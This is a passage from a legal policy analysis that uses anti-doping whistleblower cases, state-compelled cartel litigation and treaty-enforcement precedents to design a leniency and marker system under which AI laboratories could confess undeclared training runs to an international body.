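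ARD broadcast the film on 3 December 2014. Robertson says WADA's president, Craig Reedie, still hoped to resolve the matter quietly with the Russians. WADA disputes his account and points out that it launched a $1.4 million investigation within seven business days. Reedie's correspondence gives Robertson's account some support. Four months into the investigation, Reedie assured an adviser to the Russian sports minister that WADA was taking no action critical of Russia's recent anti-doping efforts.

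Whether WADA could legally have acted sooner is also disputed. A revised Code gave it explicit investigative powers from January 2015, but Travis Tygart, the head of the US anti-doping agency, insisted in December 2014 that it could already investigate. Niggli maintains that an earlier inquiry would have failed because it would have had only two people's word against a state's denials. He may be right, since Stepanova's recordings later became important evidence. But the recordings helped only because a broadcaster was willing to use them, and an AI engineer with proof of a secret training run might not find a willing broadcaster. Publishing the details could also reveal where a dangerous model was stored.

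### The Pound and McLaren inquiries

WADA appointed a three-member commission under its first president, Richard Pound. In *The Independent Commission Report #1*, Pound, McLaren and Younger (2015) found that RUSADA warned athletes about tests that were supposed to be unannounced. Its testers routinely took bribes, and it let banned athletes compete. Rodchenkov had asked for money to conceal positive results at the Moscow laboratory.

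Ahead of an audit in December 2014, WADA instructed the laboratory in writing to preserve its samples. Rodchenkov had 1,417 of them destroyed before the auditors arrived, and later admitted he did this to limit what they could find. WADA's instruction had given advance warning to the person with the most reason to destroy the evidence. An international AI body that asked a complicit regulator to preserve a data centre's logs would run the same risk.

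The evidence against the state was less complete. FSB officers regularly visited the laboratory, and the commission concluded that the state had intimidated its staff. But it could not corroborate claims that the sports ministry had directly influenced RUSADA or the laboratory. It had no written evidence of government involvement, though its members thought it naïve to suppose that doping on this scale had happened without official approval.

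The commission interviewed Rodchenkov several times in 2015, but he did not give his full account until May 2016, when he told The New York Times that at least 15 Russian medallists at the 2014 Sochi Olympics had doped under a state-run programme. According to a 2016 WADA statement, republished in Infobae's *WADA Statement Gives Insight Into Russian Investigation* (2021), this was WADA's first concrete evidence of state involvement. Robertson counters that Rodchenkov had already admitted to WADA's science director that he switched samples, and that the commission knew about the admission. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Rodchenkov could have switched samples for money without orders from the state.

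Rodchenkov also had little reason to volunteer more information in 2015. He was both the central suspect and the best potential witness, and the commission later recommended his permanent removal. An official in that position would want safety and a promise of leniency before describing orders from superiors.

WADA then asked Richard McLaren, a law professor who had served on Pound's commission, to investigate Rodchenkov's claims. In July 2016 McLaren reported that the Russian state had manipulated drug testing. His second report, in December, found that more than 1,000 athletes across 30 sports had benefited, according to The Washington Times (2016). The first report had referred to a state-sponsored system and the second to an "institutional conspiracy", and RUSADA argued that the new wording excluded the country's top officials, DW reported.

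McLaren's first report came more than three years after Stepanova confessed. A rule for setting aside a compromised national regulator would have taken effect too late to help her if it had first required proof of the state's role.

### The substantial assistance rule

WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*, in force until the end of 2026, offers leniency to athletes who give "substantial assistance". An athlete must disclose everything he or she knows about doping violations in a signed statement or recorded interview, and cooperate with any resulting case, including by testifying if asked. The information must be credible and must either form an important part of a case or be strong enough to support one.

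The organisation responsible for the athlete's case can then suspend up to three-quarters of the ban, so an athlete facing four years would serve at least one. The organisation needs approval from both WADA and the international federation to do this after an appeal decision or once the time to appeal has passed. If the athlete stops cooperating, the organisation restores the suspended part.

WADA can also agree to suspend part of a ban at any stage, at the request of the athlete or the organisation handling the case. In exceptional circumstances it can agree to no ban at all, and nobody can appeal its decision. This lets a Russian athlete bypass RUSADA, which might otherwise decide how much to reward a confession about its own misconduct. Since 2021 the rule has also covered information that leads WADA to bring a compliance case against a national agency or a laboratory.

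Other signatories of the Code must honour a decision to suspend a penalty once they have notice of it. On the length of a ban, anti-doping law therefore has the binding recognition that Kimberly-Clark lacked in the Andean Community. But recognition begins with the decision, after the athlete has handed over the information. Before then, the athlete has no protection like a marker, although they can ask to provide the information under an agreement that limits its use.

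The rule also has no queue, so a later athlete can earn the same reduction as the first if the evidence is still useful. This suits a doping programme with hundreds of participants, who may each know about a different coach or doctor. It would put less pressure to confess on two AI laboratories that each held proof of the same hidden run.

WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It widens the circumstances in which help can reduce a penalty and adds a category called "Valuable Information", according to the law firm Global Sports Advocates. If a ban would be shorter than four years, athletes will also get a 25% reduction for admitting the violation and accepting the penalty within 20 days of being charged. This reduction should speed up cases that WADA and its partners have already found, but it gives nobody a reason to reveal a violation they haven't found.

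Stepanova says she never asked for a shorter ban and served all of hers, and Robertson confirms it. Pound and colleagues write that WADA made substantial assistance agreements with the principal whistleblowers, but they don't name them in that passage. Both accounts could be true, because the agreements could have involved other people or left her ban unchanged.

### Stepanova's exclusion from the 2016 Olympics

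By 2016 Stepanova had served her ban, but she could not compete for Russia because the IAAF had suspended its Russian member federation. On 17 June the IAAF adopted a rule that let some Russian athletes apply to compete as neutrals. Two weeks later its review board unanimously accepted her application, finding that she had made a "truly exceptional contribution" to protecting clean athletes, according to the IAAF's *Stepanova eligible to compete internationally as an independent neutral athlete* (2016). She received an invitation to the European Championships in Amsterdam that July.

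A different organisation, the International Olympic Committee (IOC), ran the Olympics, and on 24 July it refused to let her compete. The IOC (2016) justified this by saying that the Olympic Charter did not provide for neutral athletes, that she had doped for at least five years, and that she had spoken out only after the Russian system stopped protecting her. It also barred every Russian athlete who had ever received a doping penalty, even one already served. The IOC thanked her for her contribution and invited her and her husband to attend as guests.

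The Stepanovs objected to each ground. They argued that the IOC could make exceptions, since it had recently created a team of refugees whom no national committee had entered. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which settles disputes in international sport, had already ruled that the IOC could not add an Olympic ban to a doping penalty an athlete had served. The IOC also wrote that Stepanova had declined to join the Russian team. According to the couple's transcript, she had told its ethics commission that she would gladly compete for Russia if the Russian Olympic Committee supported her. The committee's president had publicly ruled that out a month earlier.

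The IOC's argument about timing deserves more weight, because leniency is meant to reward early confessions. But a late confession can still earn some leniency, as Diehl's did in the grenade case. Stepanova's evidence also went far beyond the violation the IAAF had caught her for, and it exposed people who were responsible for catching doping.

Her participation in doping was an even weaker objection, since anyone who confesses to a breach has taken part in it. Two people familiar with the decision told ProPublica they believed the IOC had barred previously penalised Russians to exclude her while letting Russia compete. The South China Morning Post's *Disharmony* quoted Niggli as saying WADA was "very concerned by the message that this sends whistleblowers".

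The IOC refused her entry under its separate power to decide who could compete at the Games. It did not reimpose her ban or overturn the IAAF's favourable ruling, but neither that ruling nor the end of her ban obliged it to admit her. A laboratory could lose the value of its immunity in much the same way. If North, one of the two laboratories with the undeclared training run, received immunity that every member state had to honour, a regulator could waive the fine and still refuse permission for North's next run because it had admitted breaking the rules. An AI treaty would therefore have to specify whether immunity extends to licences, access to chips and government contracts. Regulators would need to keep the power to refuse an unsafe run, but they could be required to justify the refusal without relying on the confession alone.

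### WADA's powers after the scandal

WADA gained the power to investigate in 2015, and its intelligence and investigations department had handled 214 cases by September 2018. In 2017 it launched Speak Up!, a reporting programme that received 209 reports by the end of the year. People could already report directly to WADA through an earlier hotline. The figures suggest that Stepanova's exclusion did not stop people from reporting, but they don't show how many of those who reported had taken part in doping or how many others stayed silent.

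WADA also gained stronger powers over national agencies. After Pound's report, it declared RUSADA non-compliant with the Code and suspended the Moscow laboratory. Britain's agency then worked with WADA in Russia to cover for RUSADA and help it rebuild (UKAD, 2019). Amendments that took effect in April 2018 introduced graded penalties for organisations that break the Code, with disputes going to CAS. The penalties can affect a country's right to host events and its athletes' right to compete under its flag.

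WADA wanted the Moscow laboratory's data before ending RUSADA's suspension, but Russian authorities said a criminal investigation prevented them from releasing it. In September 2018 WADA's executive committee voted nine to two, with one abstention, to reinstate RUSADA anyway. It required, among other conditions, that the data be delivered by the end of the year and any re-analysis of samples be completed by June 2019. Critics objected that Russia had still not clearly accepted the finding that its sports ministry was involved.

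WADA later concluded that someone had altered the data before Russia handed it over. It declared RUSADA non-compliant again and sought four years of penalties, which CAS reduced to two in December 2020. The threat of suspension had led Russia to release the data, but the government controlled the evidence while the two sides negotiated.

Pound and colleagues had recommended that WADA be able to declare non-compliance provisionally in urgent cases, such as when an accredited laboratory destroyed samples without permission, and leave the appeal until afterwards. An AI body might need to act at least as fast, because an operator can delete training logs within minutes. It would also need a replacement ready to receive confessions, as Britain's agency stood in for Russia's on testing. Otherwise, suspending a national regulator would leave AI laboratories in that country with nowhere to apply.

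### Limits of the comparison

Stepanova could leave Russia and keep running. She and her husband gave up their home and careers and moved with their young son to an undisclosed location in the United States. An AI engineer might also be able to leave and keep working, but a laboratory is tied to its data centres, and its home government can keep punishing it long after it confesses.

Anti-doping bodies also have power mainly over bans and cannot waive a prison sentence. In November 2016 Russia made it a crime for coaches, sports doctors and other specialists to induce athletes to dope, according to the Council of Europe (2021). A Russian coach who confessed to WADA might get a shorter ban but also supply the evidence for a prosecution at home. AI engineers would face the same problem if a treaty required states to criminalize undeclared training runs.

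Sports bodies run the competitions that Russia wants to enter, so they can impose a serious penalty by keeping its team out. An AI body would lack this advantage, because a government with its own chips and engineers can train a model without anyone's permission.

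## Cartels ordered by governments: Italian matches and Chinese vitamin C

A firm gains from immunity only if it would otherwise face a penalty. A firm that broke a rule on its government's orders may already be able to rely on the compulsion defence, under which a firm is not liable for conduct that its own state required. The stronger that defence is, the less the firm gains by confessing.

European and American courts have considered the defence in cases about two state-backed cartels, one in Italian matches and one in Chinese vitamin C. The same issue would arise under an AI treaty whenever a laboratory took part in a state-directed breach, meaning one that a government ordered, ran or knowingly protected.

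### The Italian match consortium

In 1923 a royal decree gave the Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi (CIF), a consortium of Italian match manufacturers, the exclusive right to make and sell matches for the Italian market. Every manufacturer had to join. The finance ministry set the price and the state kept out competitors, while the CIF made sure its members paid the duty on each box. A committee divided production among the members. A state official chaired it, but the industry held the other four seats and could outvote him, according to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003).

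The case began when a German manufacturer complained that it was struggling to distribute its matches in Italy. The Italian competition authority investigated and, in July 2000, declared the match legislation contrary to EU competition law and ordered the firms to end their infringements. The CIF replied that the authority could police companies but had no power to rule on the validity of Italian laws.

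The Court sided with the authority. The EU's cartel ban applies to firms, but member states have a separate duty not to pass laws that undermine it, and EU law prevails over conflicting national law. Every organ of the state, including a competition authority in the middle of an investigation, must therefore disregard a national law that requires a cartel.

The Court held that the authority could not penalise firms for past conduct that the law had required, because people must be able to rely on the law as it stands. The firms were also protected against claims from other businesses over that conduct. Once the authority's decision became final, however, they could no longer use the law as an excuse, and the authority could penalise them for continuing the conduct. Temple Lang (2004) writes that companies have no duty to disobey the law before such a decision.

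The Court was stricter about conduct that a law merely encouraged or made easier. Firms can face penalties for such conduct even if it took place before the decision, although the authority must treat the legal background as a mitigating factor.

This distinction mattered because the CIF had apparently done more than Italian law required. Its members regularly traded production quotas with each other. The CIF had also agreed to buy a fixed share of Italy's matches from Swedish Match, a large European rival, which in return did not sell directly in Italy. The Court left the Italian court to decide how free the firms had really been.

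A match maker would have gained nothing by confessing to the compulsory quotas, since it faced no penalty for them. It might have lost, because its report could have led to the decision that ended its protection. But if the law did not require the Swedish Match agreement, a member would have had a penalty to escape by reporting it.

### The vitamin C price agreements

Price wars among Chinese vitamin C manufacturers, which supplied about 60% of the world's vitamin C by 2001, kept pushing down their earnings. The government responded with export controls. A 1997 notice required exporters to join a vitamin C subcommittee within an official trade chamber and to respect the minimum price it set. An exporter that undercut the price could lose its licence.

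China abolished that notice in 2002, soon after it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), and introduced a looser system. The chamber stamped each export contract that met the agreed minimum price, and customs refused goods whose contracts had no stamp. Companies could leave the subcommittee and still export. The minimum was $3.35 a kilogram for at least part of the period, but the manufacturers often aimed much higher. In June 2003 six of them agreed to charge at least $9.20, and within weeks all of them were quoting less, according to the Second Circuit's *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), the last appeal ruling in the case.

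American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C manufacturers in 2005, though nobody had confessed. NutraIngredients-USA's *Will vitamin C price fixing victory constrain future Chinese cartel behavior?* (2013) reports that one of the buyers' lawyers said he had found minutes of the manufacturers' meetings, including discussions of prices, which their committee had posted on the internet. The manufacturers did not dispute that they had fixed prices, but argued that their government had made them do it.

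China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in a 2006 brief, which was the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. The ministry said it had insisted that the industry agree on prices but had not chosen them itself.

The trial judge, Cogan (2011), concluded in *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* that Chinese law had not compelled the manufacturers' conduct, so they were not caught between two legal systems: "there is no rock and no hard place". He found that they had not shown they risked severe sanctions by refusing, and that any compulsion did not cover everything they had done. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2011), he thought the ministry's brief read like a "carefully crafted and phrased litigation position". An earlier judge in the case had raised the possibility that the manufacturers themselves had asked for the rules and the government had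 simply approved them.

### From the verdict to the final appeal

Three manufacturers settled before the verdict. Jiangshan paid $10.5 million, Weisheng $22.5 million and Northeast $500,000. On 14 March 2013 the jury found the remaining two defendants, Hebei Welcome and its parent company, liable for $54.1 million. The buyers' lawyers at Susman Godfrey (2013) announced a total of $162.3 million, because American antitrust law triples such damages. After adjusting for the settlements and legal fees, the court ordered the two companies to pay $147.8 million plus interest. The Chinese government quickly criticised the outcome, according to Davis Polk's *Chinese Vitamin C Producers Price-Fixing Verdict Raises Questions of Comity*.

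In 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the judgment. It held that when a foreign government appears in an American court and gives a reasonable account of its own law, the court must accept that account.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule in June 2018. American courts must give a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but may disagree with it. Clarke (2018) explains in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co* that a court should consider how clear and well supported the statement is, why the government made it, who made it, how transparent the country's legal system is, and whether the government has said the same thing before. China had earlier told the WTO something different, that it gave up export administration of vitamin C at the end of 2001. The ministry had also refused to let its officials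 testify. Clarke adds that the ministry may well have been more truthful with the American courts than with the WTO.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Chinese law had required the price fixing (Howe 2018, *Opinion analysis*). It sent that question back to the Second Circuit, which ruled for the manufacturers again in August 2021, this time by two votes to one.

The majority relied on international comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another's laws, and did not rule on the compulsion defence. The two overlap, but a firm that pleads compulsion must show that it risked serious punishment for disobeying. Under comity, the majority asked only whether Chinese law, taken at face value, made it impossible to obey American law as well. It concluded that Chinese law required the manufacturers to coordinate their prices, even though the authorities did not always enforce the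 requirement. It also considered that the companies were Chinese and met in China, that enforcing the award would irritate China, and that the United States would expect the same courtesy for its own exporters.

Judge Wesley dissented, arguing that Chinese law required at most a minimum price of $3.35 and that the manufacturers had chosen to collude on any price above that. An executive of one manufacturer had testified that nobody outside the company ordered it to charge more. The dissent seems stronger on this point, because the majority acknowledged that the stamp appeared to enforce only the minimum. An academic note, *Divined Comity*, also argues that the courts should not have dismissed the case.

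The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal on 3 October 2022, according to its docket for *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2022). After more than seventeen years of litigation, the two companies that had refused to settle owed the buyers nothing. The three that settled had agreed to pay a total of $33.5 million.

### The value of immunity to a compelled firm

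The reversals in the vitamin C case suggest that a compelled firm often can't tell whether its defence will work. Suppose a firm faces a penalty of $150 million, has a 40% chance of being caught, and believes its compulsion defence has a 50% chance of success. Immunity would then save it an expected $30 million (150 × 0.4 × 0.5). Immunity would save it nothing if courts always accepted the defence, and $60 million if they always rejected it. A treaty that left the defence vague would therefore preserve some reason to confess, but only by leaving firms unsure how a judge would read foreign law.

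The vitamin C manufacturers faced private claims for damages, which leniency often does not remove, and the Justice Department brought no criminal case against them. Their experience is evidence of how courts treat government compulsion, but only indirect evidence of how leniency would have affected them.

A firm without a defence has more reason to confess to a foreign authority, but its own government may punish it for doing so. During the vitamin C case, the ministry opposed a request for confidential documents that Northeast had exchanged with it and other agencies, even though it openly claimed responsibility for the price fixing. A government that wanted to hide its role would presumably object much more strongly.

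American courts have sometimes excused a firm whose home country forbids disclosure. The Second Circuit's ruling cites a 1958 case in which the Supreme Court excused a Swiss company for failing to produce all the documents a court had ordered, because producing them might have exposed it to criminal penalties in Switzerland. But in 2019 a different appeals court upheld a contempt finding against Chinese banks that had withheld records, even though Chinese law forbade the disclosure. It found that the banks had not shown good faith and that the records were essential to a national security investigation. An AI laboratory that kept silent about a secret training run would probably resemble the banks more than the Swiss company.

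### A laboratory under a secret order

Suppose a ministry in North's country orders North to carry out its half of the undeclared training run and forbids it to tell anyone. If the regulator in South's country discovers the run, North will want to plead compulsion there.

North would have to prove that the order existed, and the ministry would probably deny it. China risked little by claiming responsibility for vitamin C prices, because its officials regarded the policy as a legitimate way to manage exports. A government that admitted ordering a secret run would be admitting a breach of the treaty. The vitamin C manufacturers lost at trial even with their government's support, which North would not have.

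A secret order would also fit the legal tests poorly. The Second Circuit relied largely on published Chinese regulations, and North would have no such regulations to cite. Mondaq's *District Court Denies Motion for Summary Judgment in Groundbreaking Decision*, another commentary on the trial court's 2011 decision, warned that if other courts followed that decision, the compulsion defence would apply only in rare cases where a government had given its order openly and explicitly.

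Yet governments don't always put their orders in writing. Shen Sibao, the manufacturers' expert on Chinese law, told the court that a binding instruction could be a telephone call, if it came from someone with authority over the company. An AI treaty that recognised compulsion would have to accept indirect evidence, such as an unexplained delivery of government chips, payments from the ministry or testimony from the engineers who took the call.

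The defence should also cover only what the government ordered. If the ministry asked for a training run of a certain size and North then kept going for another month to improve a commercial product, the extra month would be North's own decision, much like the Swedish Match agreement, and North could still need a marker for it.

### Three possible rules for an AI treaty

The treaty could reject compulsion as a defence, accept it in full, or accept it only from laboratories that report the order. The table compares how a compelled laboratory would fare under each rule, assuming the treaty also gives immunity to the first participant to confess.

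| Rule | Laboratory stays silent and is caught | Laboratory reports first | Laboratory reports after another participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Full penalty | Immunity | Reduced penalty at best |
| Full defence | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Defence only for those who report | Full penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

Refusing the defence would be the simplest rule to apply, because no regulator would have to decide whether a secret order existed or how threatening it was. It would also give laboratories a reason to resist such orders or confess to them, and governments could not protect a favoured laboratory by ordering it to do what it already wanted to do.

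But the rule would punish some laboratories that had no real choice, and would rank them in the same queue as willing participants. If South joined the run for profit, North acted under threat, and South confessed a day before North, South would have immunity and North could be penalized.

A full defence would avoid that injustice and direct the blame at the government that gave the order. The Second Circuit reasoned partly this way when it suggested that the United States could complain to China through diplomacy or the WTO. The argument works for vitamin C because China's export policy was widely known by then. Other states cannot complain about a training run they have never heard of, and a full defence would remove the laboratory's reason to tell them. It would also reward governments for issuing orders, since each order would protect a laboratory from every foreign regulator that accepted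 it.

If laboratories could claim compulsion as a defence only by reporting it, they would still have an incentive to confess, but compelled laboratories would not have to race willing ones. Some American courts offer a partial precedent. They accept the compulsion defence only from a firm that has made every effort in good faith to comply with American law, reasoning that the firm is best placed to ask its own government to relax the rule. The Second Circuit noted that the vitamin C manufacturers had never petitioned the Chinese authorities to bring their export rules into line with American law, and left open whether this amounted to bad faith. But a firm takes much less risk in asking its own government for an exemption than in reporting that government to an international body, so the precedent supports only a modest version of the duty to report.

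That danger is the main objection to the reporting rule. The rule would offer protection from foreign penalties in exchange for a report that might put North's directors in prison at home. A laboratory under close surveillance might have no safe way to report and would then face the full penalty for staying silent. The treaty could follow the match judgment and treat a proven order as a mitigating factor for a laboratory that stayed silent. The reduction would have to be small, or laboratories would again do better by staying silent.

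The rule would also need a deadline. Because every compelled laboratory could use the defence, North would lose nothing by letting another laboratory report first, and it might withhold its evidence of the order until inspectors arrived. The treaty could require a laboratory to report within a fixed period after the order, perhaps 60 days, and before any authority had told it that it was under investigation. The treaty could allow more time if the laboratory proved that it had had no safe opportunity to report. Many late reporters would claim this, and an international body would find it hard to check.

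North might be unable to stop the run even after reporting it. In the match case, the authority's decision gave the firms legal grounds to refuse the government that had imposed the quotas, so it was fair to penalise them if they carried on. An international body's decision might not protect North in the same way if its ministry forced it to finish the run. North could keep the defence for as long as it had no real means of stopping and kept the body informed. Some governments would object to excusing a dangerous run still under way, but they would at least know where it was and could put pressure on the state that had ordered it.

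The reporting rule looks like the best of the three, provided that the treaty gives confessors some protection from their own state. Even then, it would do little for a laboratory whose staff, chips and customers were all in its own country, because foreign regulators would have almost no penalty to waive. Its engineers might value the defence more, because they could leave. They should be able to report the order and claim the defence for themselves, whether or not their employer does.

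## Ranking the international queue against national queues

A laboratory that willingly joined a breach has to confess before its partners do, and only one laboratory should count as first. When an international body and several national regulators all accept confessions, two laboratories can each be first in a different queue. An AI agreement would therefore need a rule that ranks the queues and legally binds regulators, even when the result hurts a laboratory in their own country.

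### Five ranking rules

The agreement could leave the queues separate, as most competition authorities do. Each authority would rank laboratories by when they met its own entry requirements and would ignore filings elsewhere. The EU supplements separate queues with summary applications. If the agreement did the same, a laboratory that had filed with the international body could hold its place at each national regulator with a short form, which the regulator would have to accept.

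Under an earliest-date rule, authorities would still keep their own queues, but a laboratory's first valid filing anywhere would set its date everywhere. Under international priority, the first laboratory to file with the international body would rank first everywhere, even if a rival had filed with a national regulator sooner. National queues would determine rank only when no laboratory had filed internationally.

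The remaining option is for the international body to keep a single queue, with national regulators as filing points. A laboratory could confess to its own regulator, a foreign regulator or the body itself, and whichever received the confession would add it to the same list. The US Antitrust Division already does this within one country. As BIAC explained to the OECD, an applicant can contact any of the Division's field offices, and officials then check internally that nobody else has asked for the same marker.

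### One morning's filings under each rule

Suppose North and South, the laboratories with the undeclared training run, decide to confess on the same Monday. Each describes the whole run honestly, without knowing what the other is doing.

| Time (UTC) | Filing |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | South requests a marker from its own regulator, with all the information that regulator requires |
| 09:30 | North requests a marker from the international body |
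| 09:45 | North sends a short filing to both national regulators |
| 11:00 | South requests a marker from North's regulator |
| 11:30 | South requests a marker from the international body |
| 16:00 | North sends both regulators the rest of the information they require for an ordinary marker |

The next table gives the laboratory in first place at each authority.

| Rule | International body | North's regulator | South's regulator |
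|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | North | South | South |
| Summary applications | North | North | South |
| Earliest date | South | South | South |
| International priority | North | North | North |
| Single queue | South | South | South |

With separate queues, North's short filing contains too little information to earn a marker, so North's place in its home country's queue dates from 16:00, five hours after South's. With summary applications, the short filing counts from 09:45, and North keeps first place in its own country. The worldwide marker that business groups proposed for cartels would have given the same ranking, because South's regulator could have rejected North's marker in its own territory.

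Both of these rules split first place between the laboratories, so each would have a reason to hold evidence back.

International priority avoids the split, and no national regulator can influence the order. But it is harsh on South, which confessed first, to an authority entitled to receive its confession, and lost its immunity half an hour later to a filing it could not have known about. Well-advised laboratories would learn to approach the international body first. A treaty could protect less well-advised laboratories by letting them keep their national date if they copied the filing to the body within 24 hours. With that change, South would be first everywhere, as it is under the earliest-date rule.

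The earliest-date rule rewards whoever confessed first, but it lets one dishonest regulator distort the ranking for every member. If South had confessed at noon, its regulator could record the time as 09:00, and every other member would have to honour it. Regulators would also have to ask each other about earlier filings before telling any applicant that first place was free.

The single queue puts the same laboratory first on these facts, with one register that the international body can check. It still needs a rule for when a confession counts as filed. The table uses the time when the filing point receives the confession. If the rule instead used the time when the confession reached the central register, and South's regulator took 45 minutes to forward it, North would be first. A regulator could then harm a laboratory by being slow. The treaty could use the time of receipt if the regulator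 sent the register proof of the filing within an hour, and the time the proof arrived if it took longer. A laboratory that didn't trust a regulator to be punctual could file with the international body directly.

On balance, the single queue is the best of the five, if states will accept a common register. Summary applications are the natural fallback, since no regulator has to rely on another's clock. However, WilmerHale's *Disincentives to Leniency* (2018) objected that the extra filings take time a company needs to perfect its marker and needlessly let more people know about the case. The law firm also pointed out that EU member states have little use for the information, because they do not investigate while the Commission is considering whether to take a case. That last objection would be weaker for AI, because a national regulator might need to stop a dangerous run within hours.

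### The odds of being first everywhere

Suppose the agreement has five members and a laboratory that files promptly has a 90% chance of being first at each national regulator. If the five outcomes are independent, its chance of being first at all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With a single queue, the chance is 90%. The OECD secretariat made a similar point without numbers in its 2014 paper on markers. With more authorities, a firm is more likely to miss first place at one of them, and that risk may weigh more in its decision to confess.

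Fines alone do not make the single queue cheaper. Suppose each of five regulators fines a laboratory €10 million unless it was first to confess. With separate queues, the laboratory faces five independent 10% chances of a €10 million fine, for an expected total of €5 million. With a single queue, it faces one 10% chance of paying all five fines, or €50 million, for the same expected total. Separate queues spread the risk, leaving a 33% chance of exactly one fine and only an 8% chance of two or more. A laboratory that could survive a €10 million fine but not a €50 million one might sensibly prefer separate queues.

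The comparison changes if one refusal causes most of the damage. A single country can imprison an engineer, and a single regulator can cancel the licence for a laboratory's main data centre or publish a confession that investors and customers everywhere will read. If the first refusal costs the equivalent of €50 million and later ones add nothing, the expected loss is about €20.5 million with separate queues and €5 million with a single queue.

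The 59% figure assumes that the outcomes are independent, which exaggerates the gap. A rival's lawyers will often file everywhere within the same hour, so a laboratory will be ahead of them at every authority or at none. If this happened in half of all cases and the outcomes were independent in the other half, the chance of being first everywhere would be about 75%. With perfect correlation it would be 90%, the same as with a single queue.

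Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. The OECD paper mentions time zones, office hours and the need for local lawyers, which all spread out filings that a firm would like to make at the same time. A firm can also make a separate mistake at each authority, as DHL did when its Italian filing left out road freight.

The 90% might also change. In a single queue, a laboratory that comes second loses everywhere, so each has more reason to confess quickly. But the loser also has less reason to cooperate afterwards. The agreement would need to reduce its penalty in exchange for evidence that the winner could not supply, such as the logs from its own half of the run.

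### A binding date and binding immunity

A marker can bind other authorities in two ways. If only its date binds them, a regulator must treat the laboratory as having applied at the recorded time, but can still decide that it doesn't qualify for immunity. If the immunity itself binds them, no member may penalise the laboratory once one authority has granted immunity.

The difference matters when countries disagree about who deserves leniency. According to the OECD secretariat's 2018 paper, the EU has generally allowed a cartel's ringleader to receive immunity since 2002, provided it did not coerce others. The United States excludes a sole ringleader. If AI regulators kept similar differences, a laboratory that had designed the hidden run and recruited its partner could be first in both countries but escape the penalty in only one, even with a binding date.

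Binding immunity is worth much more to a confessor, but it is also much harder for states to agree to, because they would have to accept a foreign regulator's judgment about a laboratory that had endangered their own citizens. The cartel proposals instead left each country to decide on immunity for itself.

An AI treaty could require every member to recognise the date and to honour immunity if the granting authority had applied the treaty's conditions. The international body could confirm that the authority had applied them. This would give North a predictable result without forcing other states to accept immunity that North's regulator had granted as a favour.

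The treaty would also have to deal with refusals. If a regulator decided that North did not qualify, first place in that country should pass to South, and the regulator should not be able to punish North using its own filing. Without that protection, a binding date could hurt the laboratory that held it, because North would have confessed in reliance on its place in the queue and the regulator would owe it nothing in return.

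### How a marker could acquire legal force

The weakest option is a recommendation, such as the EU network's Model Leniency Programme, which the Court of Justice held is not binding. Recommendations are quick to adopt, since most authorities can change their marker procedures without legislation. But an authority could abandon the arrangement just as easily, perhaps after a laboratory had relied on it and confessed.

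At the other extreme, a treaty rule can have direct effect, so national courts apply it without further legislation. EU law worked this way in the Italian match case, where it required a national authority to disregard an Italian statute. Under such a rule, North could go to court if a regulator ignored its marker. Few governments would likely give a new worldwide body that much power over their courts.

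The remaining option is a treaty duty backed by national legislation. Two American cases show why the United States would need the legislation even if the Senate had approved the treaty.

José Ernesto Medellín was on death row in Texas. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, ruled that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, of their rights under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. It held that they were entitled to have their convictions reviewed. President George W. Bush then declared in a memorandum that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the ruling. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the memorandum bound the Texas courts.

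Under the UN Charter, the United States "undertakes to comply" with such rulings, which the justices read as a commitment to future action by the political branches. A treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if its text shows that it was meant to take effect on its own and the Senate approves it on that basis. The President could not turn the commitment into domestic law alone. A clause in an AI treaty under which each state "undertakes to honour" international markers could easily fail in the same way.

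The parallel with Texas is close because New York, California and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI. If the federal government promised to honour North's marker but Congress passed no statute, a New York official could still fine North under New York law, and the President could not order the state to stop.

Careful drafting might make the treaty itself effective in American courts, but a marker would be created years after the Senate's vote, when an international official entered it in a register. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) also concerned an international decision made after the Senate had approved the treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans the fumigant methyl bromide except for uses its members agree are critical. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons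 for 2005, including 7,659 from new production, and said countries should take existing stocks into account. An environmental group sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), arguing that the agency's rule ignored the conditions attached to the exemption.

Congress had told the EPA to grant exemptions only so far as the Protocol allowed. Even so, the judges held that the members' later decisions were not law that a federal court could enforce. If those decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed others to amend a treaty without the Senate's consent. The judges compared the case to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and wrote that nobody would say this agreement had changed American law.

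The ruling has limits that affect markers. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, emphasised that the members' decisions had filled gaps in the Protocol instead of interpreting it. He noted that the court had not decided whether the United States is bound by a tribunal whose judgments it has agreed to accept. The majority also said that the executive branch may, within existing statutes, make international agreements that limit its own conduct. A federal regulator with discretion over penalties could therefore honour North's marker as a matter of policy, though that policy could change after the next election.

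Congress could give North something firmer by requiring American regulators, federal and state, to treat the date in the international register as the date of application. This seems less exposed to the constitutional objection than the methyl bromide decisions were, because Congress would have fixed the legal consequence in advance and the international body would only record a time. American patent law similarly lets an inventor rely on the date of an earlier foreign application. However, no court has ruled on a register of confessions, and a statute that also made foreign grants of immunity binding would raise harder questions.

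Other members would probably need legislation too. In the *Medellín* case, nobody could name a country whose courts treated the international court's judgments as binding domestic law. The AI body should publish a list of the countries where its markers have legal force, so that a laboratory's lawyers can advise it to file separately in the other countries.

### Blocking markers and easy regulators

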